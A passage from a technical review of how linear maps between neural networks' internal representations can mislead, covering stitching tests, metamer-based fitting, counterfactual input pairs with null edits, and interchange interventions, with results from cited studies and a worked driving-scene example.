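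Other results depend on what the teacher passes on. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model trained to count letters wrote answers to general instructions. A student from a different model family learned nothing about counting from those answers, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for a control student, although direct training raised the same model to 80.9%. But Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, finds that a preference for a single word can pass between language models regardless of their starting weights. It passes through related words, whose output vectors are similar in separately trained models. Two models might respond to such a trace in corresponding ways, in which case it would do a map little harm.

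### Training a student and fitting a map

These experiments all change the student's weights, whereas fitting a map leaves both models frozen, and a noise image adds only one row to X and one to Y. A student's 55% on digits therefore isn't an estimate of how well a map fitted on noise would work. A linear map might also connect a student's activations on noise to those of an unrelated teacher, even though the student failed to learn from that teacher.

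A network's response to noise depends on its starting weights and on what it has since learned. Two models that people want to align usually share neither starting weights nor output layers, so a noise anchor may pair two unrelated responses, as in the earlier example that paired (0.4, −0.7) with 1.9.

Noise images did help in federated learning, probably because the clients trained on them. Two further results from Tang and colleagues, who built the virtual homogeneity system, support this reading. They plotted the features of three clients that had trained on the shared noise without the penalty tying it to real images. The features agreed on the noise, but on real images they agreed only slightly better than those of clients that had never trained on it. Accuracy still rose, which the researchers suggest may come partly from learning simple visual features and from having more classes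 to tell apart. They also trained the shared model on noise first and then on real images alone. This gave 80.4% accuracy, hardly more than the 80.0% without noise, whereas clients benefited when they kept training on the noise alongside their own images.

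## Stitching tests: maps that work without a shared representation

A small fitting error can hide an artefact, so it seems sensible to test a map by running the rest of model B on its output. If the stitched model classifies as well as B does by itself, B's later layers must be able to use something in the mapped representations. But a map trained to give good outputs can succeed even when its inputs are noise, so this result doesn't show that the two models represent similar information, though researchers have often concluded that it does.

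### Models that use different cues

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained image classifiers and controlled which cues the classifiers could use. One dataset had handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a different colour for each digit, so a classifier could use either shape or colour. In another, the colours were random and only shape predicted the label. A third contained patches of colour with no digits.

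They cut two networks at the same depth and joined the first part of one to the last part of the other with a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same small affine map at every position in the image. They fitted the convolution by task loss matching on the images whose shape and colour agreed. The shape network alone scored 97.8% on these images. When the colour-patch network supplied the first layers, accuracy rose to 99.9%.

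The reverse stitch, with the shape network's first layers and the colour network's last, also raised the colour network's accuracy, from 68.6% to 98.5%. Some researchers would take the first rise to mean that the colour network's representation is better than the shape network's own, but the same reasoning applied to the second rise leads to the opposite conclusion.

The colour network's early layers might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used only colour patches, which contain no digits, to fit and test a map into a network trained on greyscale digits. The stitched model scored 100% at every layer they tried. It also scored 100% in a single run where the first part of the model had random weights.

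Another experiment stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. Both parts come from the same network, so we know the true correspondence between their representations. The map learned a different one, and at the later layers the stitched network performed about as well as the original.

### Clustered noise

In the most extreme test, Smith and colleagues used random vectors instead of a first model's activations. They drew one vector for each class, made thousands of slightly noisy copies of each, and fed these to the map. The receiving network was a ResNet-50 trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They also connected a network that processed photographs from ten ImageNet classes to one trained to recognise ten kinds of birdsong. The table gives the stitched models' accuracy in per cent.

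| Position of the map | Clustered noise into ImageNet network | ImageNet photographs into birdsong network |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| Before block 2 | 4.1 | 19.0 |
| Before block 3 | 96.6 | 25.0 |
| Before block 4 | 100 | 46.2 |
| Before block 5 | 100 | 75.6 |
| Before the final layer | 100 | 88.4 |
| Receiving network on its own task | 76.1 | 78.0 |

A little linear algebra explains how this is possible. Suppose there are ten classes. Let the rows of C be the centres of the ten clusters, and let the rows of T be ten vectors that the receiving network's later layers assign to the right classes. The map has to satisfy

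CM = T.

If the rows of C are linearly independent, some M satisfies this for any choice of T. Ten random vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost certain to be independent. Points near a centre then land near its target, so an unrestricted linear map can connect any ten tight clusters to any ten classes. A 1×1 convolution has less freedom, since it must use the same small matrix at every position. This may partly explain the failures at the early layers, though the researchers also think longer training might have helped there.

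The explanation predicts that looser clusters will be harder to stitch, and they were. Doubling the radius of the noise around each centre from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced accuracy on a digit network from 99.7% to 96.0%.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves more generally that training a stitch with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is equivalent to minimising the usable information about the label that B's representation adds to A's. If A's representation already determines the label, B's adds nothing, whichever features A used. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large pretrained vision models are reliably stitchable with appropriate training. This is useful for combining such models, but it is weak evidence that they share features.

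### Representations that model B never produces

A third driving model, C, shows what can go wrong. C has no coordinate for people, but has a coordinate c that is 1 when an ambulance is in view and 0 otherwise. In the stitching data, an ambulance is beside every person lying on the road, and x1 is always 1. Model B's coordinate is therefore 5 when there is a person and 2 when there isn't. Suppose B's later layers brake when the coordinate exceeds 3.5.

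The map 2 + kc gives the right decision in all these scenes if k is greater than 1.5. Direct matching sets k to 3, which reproduces B's own values. Task loss matching doesn't hold k at 3, since a larger k may make the decision to brake more confident. If k reaches 100, the mapped value is 102, which B never produces on its own. With any k, the stitched model fails to brake for a person when the ambulance hasn't arrived yet.

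Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether task loss matching really produces such values. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, then stitched each network to itself, from every block to every other block. A map that changes nothing stitches a block to itself perfectly, so each block should come out as most similar to itself.

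Direct matching passed this test every time. Task loss matching picked the right block in 63.75% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24.17% for ViT-Ti. Training on the task must have caused the failures, because each map started from the direct matching solution.

In one set of ResNet experiments, Balogh and Jelasity mapped the output of the last block back to the position after the first block, so the image went through most of the network twice. The stitched network was as accurate as the original. The last block had already separated the classes, so the map only had to keep them separate through the remaining layers.

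The researchers trained a detector for each layer to test whether mapped activations were normal for the layer that received them. They trained each detector first to classify the layer's own activations, and then to score activations from CIFAR-like images differently from those from a large set of unrelated images. The detectors distinguished mapped activations from real ones with an AUROC of 1.00 for the map from the last block to the first, and 0.55, close to chance, for the map from the first block to itself.

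Most of the maps from task loss matching produced activations that the detectors could separate from real ones. Direct matching gave high accuracy only where its outputs looked normal. A few of the detector scores for task loss matching were far below 0.5, including one of 0.10. In those cases the detector still separated the two, but it scored the mapped activations as more typical than the real ones. "Out of distribution" is therefore a slightly misleading label for task loss matching as a whole.

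The advantage of direct matching is also less clear between separately trained networks. Judged by stitched accuracy, direct matching found the corresponding block in 66% of cases for ResNet-18, compared with 35% for task loss matching. For ViT-Ti, the figures were 12% and 10%, compared with 8% for guessing.

Direct matching doesn't help with model C either, because C reproduced B's values exactly and still relied on the ambulance. No objective can separate the ambulance from the person if it is fitted only on scenes where they always appear together.

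### Fitting the map on metamers

The correlation has to be broken somehow, and Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, do this with metamers, which are inputs optimised to give one model nearly the same representation as a natural input. If model A represents two inputs identically, any model stitched onto A must treat them identically too. If B by itself treats them differently, it uses information that A has discarded. The procedure is as follows:

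1. Make a metamer of each training image for model A at the stitching layer, starting from random noise.
2. Replace every training image with its metamer, keeping the label.
3. Fit the map on the metamers, with B's own responses to them as the targets.
4. Test the stitched model on natural images and compare its outputs with B's.

The researchers compare this with standard stitching, which fits the map on the natural images. Both maps start from a direct matching solution for 500 natural images, so the starting point can't explain any difference between them.

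In the driving example, suppose we have a metamer for model C of a scene with a person and an ambulance. The metamer must contain whatever makes c equal to 1, but nothing in the optimisation adds a person. If B gives 2 for the metamer, as it does for an empty road, the fitted weight on c is 0. The stitched model then gives 2 for the real scene, where B gives 5, and this disagreement shows that C doesn't represent people.

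Athanasiadis and colleagues fit the map with four objectives. Let sₗ be the stitched model's activations at layer l, bₗ be B's own activations for the same input, and j be the layer where the map feeds into B.

- Direct matching minimises the distance ‖sⱼ − bⱼ‖.
- Functional latent alignment, which they introduce, minimises the average of ‖sₗ − bₗ‖/‖bₗ‖ over layers from j to the last one before the classifier.
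- Soft label matching minimises the cross-entropy between the stitched model's output probabilities and B's.
- Hard label matching minimises the cross-entropy between the stitched model's output and the correct label.

Soft and hard label matching are both forms of task loss matching. Hard label matching doesn't use B's own response to the input, so it can't detect when B responds differently to a metamer than to the original. It serves as a control.

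They score the results by agreement with B rather than by accuracy. If p and q are the output probabilities of B and the stitched model, the agreement is

p·q / max(p·p, q·q).

Suppose B gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the stitched model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The agreement is 0.58/0.82, or about 0.71, compared with 1 for identical outputs.

### Injected pixels

The most informative experiment stitches together two networks known to rely on different information. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with added pixels whose colour gave away the class. It relied on these pixels so heavily that it did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images. The end model, B, was trained on ordinary images and classified about equally well with or without the pixels.

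Standard stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four objectives, although the two networks used different cues. But with metamers, agreement soon fell to chance for the three objectives that use B's responses.

The researchers also tried three front models that were more like B: B itself, a network with different starting weights, and a network that had learned its features without labels. The more the front model differed from B, the more sharply agreement fell with metamers. Some loss of agreement is therefore expected even between networks trained on the same images, and the pixel network's result is striking because its loss was much greater.

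A second experiment tested whether the map could pick up a cue that neither network had learned. The front model had trained on ten ImageNet classes and B on CIFAR-10, and the cue pixels appeared only in the images used to fit and test the map. The researchers measured the stitched model's reliance on these pixels as its agreement with B when they were in place minus its agreement when they were swapped between classes.

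Standard stitching relied on the pixels under every objective, most heavily when each class also had a fixed pixel position. With metamers, this reliance fell greatly and was often close to zero. The exceptions were mainly among vision transformers, where soft label matching still relied on the pixels somewhat. On the smallest transformer, direct matching reduced the reliance much more than functional latent alignment did.

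An injected pixel is much like a generator trace. The front model detects it, and it predicts B's response in the fitting data only because both depend on the class. On metamers, B's response probably no longer follows the pixel, so the fitted map is less likely to use it. Metamers may therefore reduce this kind of artefact, provided they don't introduce another.

### Robust and non-robust networks

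In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity used hard label matching and found, surprisingly, that adversarially trained networks are functionally similar to ordinary ones. Athanasiadis and colleagues revisited this result by training two networks of each kind and stitching them in every combination, with separate fits for clean and adversarial images. Under standard direct matching and functional latent alignment, all the networks again appeared compatible. Tests with metamers showed clear differences, and agreement was consistently highest when both networks were adversarially trained.

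This fits the earlier metamer experiments, in which adversarial training made networks share far more of their invariances. But the quality of the metamers may also contribute. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) showed people metamers and asked whether each looked more like the original photograph or the noise the optimisation started from. People chose the photograph for 5% of an ordinary ResNet-50's metamers and 99.5% of a robust one's. B therefore receives natural-looking images when the front model is robust and something close to static when it isn't.

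Image quality can't be the whole explanation. A robust front model has good metamers whichever network follows it, yet agreement was highest when the end model was robust too. Ordinary networks also respond unreliably to metamers that look natural to people. In the 2022 experiments by Nanda and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 put only 56% of a robust network's metamers in the same class as the robust network did, and the robust network matched the ResNet-18's class for 14% of the ResNet-18's metamers.

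Agreement between robust networks may depend on how they were made robust. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained all their robust networks with the same method. Nanda and colleagues compared networks that were about equally robust but trained with three different methods. The shared invariance scores were mostly around 0.5, far below the 0.93 for two networks trained with the same method.

### From a failed fit to unlike models

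When a map fitted on metamers fails on natural images, it is tempting to conclude that the models work differently. The argument runs:

1. If A and B rely on the same features, B responds to A's metamers as it does to the original images.
2. If B responds in this way, a map fitted on the metamers works on natural images.
3. The fitted map doesn't work on natural images.
4. Therefore A and B don't rely on the same features.

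The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first two are doubtful.

Premise 2 assumes that training finds the right map, but training can fail to find it even when the two models are identical. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a larger vision transformer, ViT-Base, to itself using metamers and soft label matching on a hundred ImageNet classes. The correct map leaves every vector unchanged, but training did not recover it, which the researchers count as a failed sanity check.

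Smith and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in ordinary stitching, where a failure may mean either that no good linear map exists or that training didn't find it. This weakens Balogh and Jelasity's suggestion that task loss matching can still provide evidence against similarity, even though it is unreliable as evidence for it. Stitching a model to itself with the same settings at least shows whether the training procedure works in the easiest case.

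Premise 1 is the bigger problem, because a metamer made for A may be far from B's data manifold. In the original driving models, y = 2x1 + 3x2 holds in every real scene. Suppose someone makes metamers for A of the three empty roads and the road with a person, so that A represents them as (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 1). B responds normally to the first three, with 2, 4 and 6, but responds to the last with 0.3 because it looks like static. The fit then gives x2 a weight of −1.7, so for a real person on the road, the stitched model predicts 0.3 when B gives 5.

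Models A and C both fail when judged by agreement alone. But unlike C, which can't detect people at all, A detects them perfectly well, and a correct map from A to B exists.

Real networks behave somewhat like this. The two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their starting weights agreed closely on natural images but not on each other's metamers.

A test that compares two models on all possible inputs should detect such a difference, and metamers are useful for that purpose. Nanda and colleagues argue that natural data alone can't reveal a model's invariances, because an invariance concerns what happens when someone changes the input. But someone who wants to use a probe on real footage only needs a map that is correct for real footage, and a failure on metamers doesn't show that no such map exists.

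The result may also depend on which metamers one uses, since a model has many for each image. Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of making them. A penalty on noise-like textures gave an ordinary network's metamers some of the original image's colour patterns. A term that rewarded visual difference from the original produced metamers that looked nothing like it, even for robust networks. Nanda and colleagues recommend using neither when comparing models, and Athanasiadis and colleagues use neither. Leaving both out avoids steering the metamers towards or away from natural images, but ordinary networks' metamers then look like noise.

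A successful fit is easier to interpret. If a map trained on A's metamers reproduces B's outputs on natural images, B probably responds to the metamers much as it does to the original images. This result is most informative at deep layers, because an early layer has discarded little information and its metamers may be close copies of the originals.

### The hard-label control

Athanasiadis and colleagues knew that badly made metamers could explain their results, so they also fitted maps on the metamers with hard label matching and tested them on natural images. These maps behaved much like those from standard stitching. This rules out the possibility that the metamers had lost their class information for A, or that A represented them too differently from natural images for a map to work on both.

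But the control doesn't test how B responds to the metamers. With hard labels, A processes the metamer, the map converts A's representation, and B's later layers produce an output that training compares with the label. B's early layers never receive the metamer. The other three objectives require B to process the metamer itself, starting from the pixels, and an unnatural input could disrupt that processing. The control therefore can't distinguish a model B that uses different cues from one whose processing is disrupted by noise.

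A second check has the same gap. The researchers stitched a network to itself, giving the original image to one copy and its metamer to the other. With direct matching the fit was nearly perfect, which confirms that the two inputs had almost the same representation at the stitching layer. With hard labels, there was little divergence on CIFAR-10 but a noticeable amount on ImageNet-100, starting in the early or middle layers. The researchers argue that this divergence can't explain their main results, because agreement there mostly fell steadily with depth. But both copies were the network the metamers had been made for, so the check doesn't test how a different network would respond.

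The pixel experiment is still the best evidence that the method detects different cues. The network with different starting weights also had metamers made from noise, but its agreement with B fell much less than the pixel network's. If the strangeness of the inputs were the only cause, the two drops would probably be closer. The comparison is imperfect because a network that uses only a few pixels constrains little of the rest of the image, so its metamers may be even less natural.

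Running the detectors that Balogh and Jelasity trained for each layer on B's own activations for A's metamers would show whether B was in an unusual state when it supplied the targets for the fit. If its activations looked normal and the fit still failed, different cues would be a more likely explanation, though not a certain one.

Nobody planted the cues in the comparison of robust and ordinary networks, so there is no known answer to check against. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge the lack of an "oracle" measure of functional similarity as an inherent limitation, and they judge their method by whether its results match intuitive expectations. They also find that no objective is clearly best, because those that achieve higher agreement tend to rely more on cues that neither model had learned.

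## Counterfactual pairs: fitting and testing maps on changes

Metamers can stop a map from relying on a misleading cue, but they may put model B in a state that no real input produces. Counterfactual pairs address the same problem with more ordinary inputs. Researchers give both models an input and an edited version of it, then fit the map to predict the change in B's representation from the change in A's. Subtracting one version's representation from the other's removes anything that adds the same amount to both, which can include a generator trace.

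### Fitting a map to changes

For each pair, let x and y be the two models' representations of the first input, and x′ and y′ their representations of the edited one. The changes are Δx = x′ − x and Δy = y′ − y. Stacking them gives the matrices ΔX and ΔY, and the fit minimises

‖ΔX M − ΔY‖².

An affine map's offset cancels in the subtraction, so changes can't determine it. They also can't determine the weights for anything the edits don't alter. It therefore makes sense to fit the map on natural anchors and changes together.

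In the driving example, a single rendering of a road with a person on it gave a weight of 7 on x2, because the renderer's sharp shadows added 4 to model B's coordinate. Suppose we render the road twice, first without the person and then with. Model A represents the images as (1, 0) and (1, 1), and model B represents them as 6 and 9. Both of B's values are 4 too high, so the error cancels when we subtract them. A's change is (0, 1) and B's is 3, so the weight on x2 is 3. The recorded empty roads fix the weight on x1 at 2, and the map correctly predicts 5 for a real scene with a person on the road.

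If the same two renderings were used as separate anchors, the prediction for (1, 1) would still be 9. Subtracting works because it is equivalent to giving each pair its own offset, which here is 4, the size of the trace. The trace can therefore differ from pair to pair. For example, a renderer that lowers B's coordinate by 1 would give coordinates of 1 and 4, and the change would still be 3.

The subtraction also removes other things that B represents and A does not, such as the weather, as long as the edit doesn't change them. An incomplete edit does little harm. If the figure is so faint that A's change is (0, 0.5), B's change should be 1.5, and the weight is again 3. But noise matters more when the figure is faint, and subtraction increases the noise by a factor of √2 compared with a single image if the noise in the two images is independent.

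The earlier error formula still applies, with differences in place of single values. If E and E′ are what the correct map fails to explain about B's representations of the first and second images, the fitted map is wrong by

(ΔXᵀΔX)⁻¹ΔXᵀ(E′ − E).

So the trace can be large, as long as it is equal in both images. We can't confirm this from the residual, because a single pair along x2 has a leverage of 1, so the map fits it exactly whatever B gives.

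### Edits that affect only one image

A counterfactual anchor usually starts from an unedited recorded image. Suppose someone edits a person into a recorded frame of an empty road, and the editing adds 4 to B's coordinate, as rendering did. B gives 2 for the recorded frame and 9 for the edited one. The change of 7 includes the 4 added by editing, so the fit again gives the wrong weight of 7.

A null edit solves this. The same editor repaints the same patch of the frame with empty road, which adds the trace without changing the content. B gives 6 for this image, and the change from 6 to 9 is 3. Even an imperfect null edit helps. If repainting the road added only 3 to B's coordinate, the change would be 4, and the error in the weight would be 1 instead of 4.

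Repainting is necessary because editors can alter parts of an image they weren't asked to change. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a chosen region of a photograph. Many such generators compress the whole image with an autoencoder and then rebuild it, slightly changing fine detail throughout. One detector of AI-generated images flagged 1% of real photographs, 89% of inpainted ones, and 91% of unedited photographs that had passed through the autoencoder. It flagged 10% of images from an inpainter that works directly on pixels.

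Nebioglu and colleagues attribute 97% of the change in the background's frequencies to the autoencoder alone. Passing the recorded frame through the same autoencoder should therefore reproduce most of that change. It would not reproduce any trace in the generated patch, so repainting the patch is the better control.

Null edits are already used to test image editors. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) applies one repeatedly and measures how far the image drifts from the original, a test called composition. A separate test, effectiveness, uses trained predictors to check whether a real edit produced the requested change. With a perfect composition score, a null edit changes nothing, which is good for an editor but may make the null edit useless as a control for a map.

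*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that leaves the compressed image unchanged when the old and new attributes are the same. Many editors convert an image to noise and then regenerate it with the new attributes, and the two steps never cancel exactly. This editor instead moves the compressed image directly, following the difference between what the generator would do under the old attributes and under the new ones. In a null edit, where the attributes stay the same, that difference is zero at every step. The result contains the autoencoder's trace but none from the editing step, whereas a real edit may contain both. A matching control would therefore require the editor to repaint the patch.

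### Rewriting twice

With text, a null edit is harder to define, because a language model asked to change nothing may copy the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a second rewrite instead. It estimates how an attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, affects the score from a reward model, which rates the quality of answers. A language model rewrites the text to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. *RATE* compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original's score.

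They tested this on film reviews. The attribute was whether a review began with a vowel, which should hardly affect the score, and they added typos only to reviews that began with one. GPT-4o, which rewrote the reviews, also corrected typos without being asked. In one example, the original scored −7.6, while the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite both scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, so it counts the 2-point difference as an effect of the first letter. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives 0. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

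Reber and colleagues prove that their method correctly estimates the attribute's average effect on the score under two assumptions. The unintended changes must have the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. The experiments use one model's score, but the same pairs could supply changes for fitting a map between two models.

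Typos suit this method because a rewriter can correct them only once, but other traces can build up with each pass. Suppose the image editor adds a person and then removes it, and each pass adds 4 to B's coordinate. The image with the person then gives 9 and the final empty road gives 10, so the change is −1 instead of 3. Something similar may occur with real editors. On brain scans, Vishnubhatla and colleagues enlarged the fluid-filled cavities and then restored their original size. With the editor that goes through noise, the restored scan was at a perceptual distance of 0.43 from the original, although a single edit typically moved a scan only 0.15. With the direct method, the restored scan was 0.05 from the original, and a single edit typically moved a scan 0.06.

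### Traces that do not simply add

A trace can be the same in both images and still fail to cancel, because neural networks are nonlinear. Suppose a dark rendering lowers B's coordinate by 4, and B replaces negative values with zero, as many networks do. The coordinate for the empty road would be −2 but becomes 0, and the coordinate for the road with a person is 1. The change is 1, so the weight on x2 is 1 instead of 3. The null edit is perfect here, so the error comes entirely from B's response.

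Cancellation is more reliable for small changes. Write B(s) for model B's representation of a scene s, δ for the edit and τ for the trace. If both are small, then

B(s + δ + τ) − B(s + τ) ≈ J_B(s)δ,

where J_B(s) contains the derivatives of B's representation with respect to the input. The trace has disappeared from the right-hand side. Among the terms left out, the largest that depends on the trace involves the product of δ and τ, and it grows with the curvature of B's response. Editing a person into a frame is not a small change, so a null edit may remove only part of the trace.

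Researchers had already compared networks by their derivatives for other purposes. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) trains one network to match both another's outputs and how those outputs change with the input. The matrix of derivatives has the same size for any two networks with the same inputs and outputs, so their architectures can differ. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) compares internal representations by their sensitivity, using the matrix J(s)ᵀJ(s). For a small edit δ, δᵀJ(s)ᵀJ(s)δ is the squared length of the change in the representation. The matrix's rows and columns correspond to input coordinates, so one can compare two models without fitting a map between them. But one has to choose which edits count, because two models may be equally sensitive to changes in shadows but differ in their sensitivity to changes in people.

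Matching changes can also discourage solutions that exploit a model's peculiarities. *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) adapts an image generator to a text description with CLIP, which represents images and text in one space. When training only moved each image's representation towards that of the text, the generator learned pixel-level perturbations that fooled CLIP. *StyleGAN-NADA* therefore trains the generator so that the change from the old image's representation to the new one's points in the same direction as the change from the old description's to the new one's. A perturbation then has to work for many different starting images, which is harder. But a trace that affects every edited image in the same way would pass this test, so the test doesn't replace the null edit.

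### A model trained to predict changes

Changes can also be a training target within a single model. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *CI-JEPA*, start from I-JEPA, an image model that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. They add a second task. The encoder processes an image and an edited copy, giving representations Z and Z_CF, and a predictor has to estimate

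ΔZ = Z_CF − Z.

The predictor receives a learned vector representing the edit and a mask indicating whether there was an edit. The training loss is the original I-JEPA loss plus a weighted penalty for errors in the estimated change.

The images were photographs of flowers, and each edit either covered the flower's centre or tinted or blurred the background. Dutta and colleagues hoped the encoder would respond more to the flower than to the background. The average size of ΔZ was 4.42 for the covered centre, 3.48 for the tint and 2.83 for the blur, as they had hoped. But they warn that the strength of the edits, the area edited and editing artefacts may explain the order. They also did not measure these changes in the models without the extra task. A classifier trained on the new model's representations scored 78.14% on 1,020 validation images, compared with 77.55% for ordinary I-JEPA, a difference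 of six images.

Only one of the two images has its centre covered, so ΔZ combines the effect of losing the centre with the effect of adding a patch. A suitable control would cover an equal area of background. The experiment uses only one model and fits no map, but a map fitted on such changes could learn how two models respond to patches instead of flowers.

### Altered sentences for one model

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla use altered sentences to find out what agreement between language models depends on. Their main method, counterfactual representational similarity analysis, compares models without fitting a map. As in their comparison of natural sentences and nonwords, they rank the distances between sentences in each model and correlate the rankings. Model A receives only the intact sentences. For model B, they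 replace the distance between sentences i and j with the distance between intact sentence i and the altered version of sentence j. They leave out the distance between a sentence and its own altered version.

The tests covered four kinds of alteration, with 750 pairs of sentences for each. Changing the logical scope turns "Nobody is riding the bicycle" into "A person is riding the bicycle". Changing the event roles turns "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president". The third kind changes the structure of a clause, and the fourth reverses the order of two sentences.

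Changing logical scope reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18, while the other three changes hardly affected it. In a separate experiment, intact sentences scored 0.47. Replacing B's sentences with paraphrases reduced this only to 0.44, but shuffling the words reduced it to 0.22. In the first layer, shuffled sentences agreed almost as well as intact ones and better than paraphrases, but in later layers paraphrases agreed better than shuffled sentences.

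The models might represent the role swap accurately even if their agreement on the swapped sentences rests largely on shared words, as Wu and Khosla conclude. If swapping the president and the doctor moves a sentence only slightly compared with its distance from the other 749, the ranking of distances stays almost the same. Both models could still encode that small movement, and a map could translate it correctly. The large drop for logical scope also has more than one possible cause, since the researchers note that an alteration may change several properties of a sentence at once.

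They also repeated the analysis with an orthogonal map and an unrestricted linear map from B to A, both fitted on intact sentences and then kept fixed. They gave B the altered sentences and correlated the mapped representations with A's representations of the intact ones. Altering logical scope again caused by far the largest drop in correlation.

Even this version would be a misleading test of whether the map translates the altered state correctly, because only one model received the alteration. In the driving example, suppose the model whose representation goes through the map receives the road with a person, (1, 1), while the other model still receives the empty road and gives 2. The correct map predicts 5, which differs from the other model's output by 3. A map with a weight of 0 on x2 predicts 2 and matches perfectly. The worse map scores better because it ignores the alteration. A drop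 in agreement therefore indicates that the alteration matters to the mapped representation, which is what Wu and Khosla set out to measure.

### Testing a map on changes

To test translation, both models have to receive both versions. One fits the map on other inputs, keeps it fixed, and compares the change it predicts with the change that occurs in B. A simple score is

‖Δx M − Δy‖² / ‖Δy‖²,

which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a map that predicts no change at all. When the true change is 3, the correct map scores 0, the map that ignores people scores 1, and the contaminated map, with a weight of 7, scores 16/9, or about 1.78.

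Test pairs need null edits as much as the pairs used for fitting do. If only the second image has gone through the editor, B's change is 7. The contaminated map then scores 0 and the correct map scores 16/49, or about 0.33, so the wrong map does better on the test. For sentences, the same language model could write both versions, one that preserves the meaning and one that changes the negation.

It would also help to compare each predicted change with B's change for a different sentence. If the score is hardly any worse, the map may have captured only the average effect of negation.

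*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) runs a related test on steering vectors. It takes the difference between a small model's activations on contrasting sets of prompts, maps it into a larger model and checks whether it still steers behaviour. Its formula adds the affine map's offset to the mapped vector, which shifts every steering vector by the same amount. The offset should cancel when the map is applied to a difference between activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* points out that probes need a different rule from steering vectors. A steering vector goes through the map from model A to model B, while a probe trained on A goes through the transpose of the map from B to A. The two rules agree when the map is orthogonal.

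The clearest results come from Murphy and Brostow, who fitted their maps on one direction per word instead of on activations. They then took a change the maps had not been fitted on, such as "elephant" minus "dog", from a text-only language model and mapped it into Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. There they added it to the representation of a photograph of a dog. With maps fitted on 512 words, Qwen3-VL's answers named the new object 80% of the time, compared with 41% for maps fitted on activations for the same words. When they added the change to one half of a picture of two dogs, the answers named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests.

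Fitting on directions is not always better than fitting on activations. Between language models, rotations fitted either way transferred the side effects of steering about equally well. These tests measure how a change affects B's output, so a mapped change could pass without matching the change a real edit would cause in B.

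## Counterfactual states built inside the models

Rendered, edited and rewritten inputs can carry traces of how they were made. Researchers can avoid these traces by building the missing state directly in a model's activations. They run the model on two inputs and replace part of an activation vector from one run with the same part from the other. This is called an interchange intervention or activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms.

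### Interchange interventions

Let hₜ be the target state, which receives the new part, and hₛ the source state, which supplies it. The built state is

ĥ = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qhₜ + DQhₛ].

Q is an invertible matrix that changes coordinates so that the part to replace has its own coordinates. D is a diagonal matrix with ones at those coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The model then continues its computation from ĥ instead of hₜ.

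*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition. The target prompt contains 27 + 64, which requires carrying a one into the tens column, and the source prompt contains 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the swap replaces only the part of the state that records the carry, the model should answer 81 instead of 91.

In the driving example, the target could be a recorded empty road, (1, 0), and the source a photograph of a person lying on a beach, which model A represents as (0, 1). Replacing the target's x2 with the source's gives (1, 1), the same state as for a real scene with a person on the road. No renderer or editor was involved, so there is no generator trace. But a swap of x2 can only supply values that some source already has, so swaps among empty roads always leave it at 0. The swap also requires knowing which part of the state represents the person, and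 the rest of the model may never have processed such a state.

If the swaps replace corresponding parts in both models, built states add no information for direct matching, just as mixtures of representations add none. In this example, the beach photograph alone determines the weight on x2. The new information comes from what the models do when they continue from the built states.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds Q through training. A researcher writes a simple algorithm that the model might follow, such as column addition with a carry, and works out the answer each swap should produce. Training then adjusts Q, with the model frozen, to make the swaps produce those answers. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

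### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to two models by taking the source from one and the target from the other. For a swap from model A to model B, the built state is

ĥ_B = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + DQ_A h_A].

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run A on one input and B on another, and record a state from each.
2. Multiply each state by its own model's matrix, Q_A or Q_B. Both matrices are rotations with an overall scale factor.
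3. Replace the first d coordinates of B's rotated state with those of A's.
4. Undo B's rotation and let B continue from the result.
5. Compare B's output with what a successful swap should give. If the aim is to transfer everything that affects behaviour, this is the output A itself would have produced.
6. Adjust the two matrices to reduce the error, leaving both models frozen.

Training averages the error over swaps from A to B, from B to A, within A and within B. The within-model swaps train each matrix to put the information its model uses into the first d coordinates and everything else into the rest. The final score is the accuracy on new swaps in the worst-performing direction.

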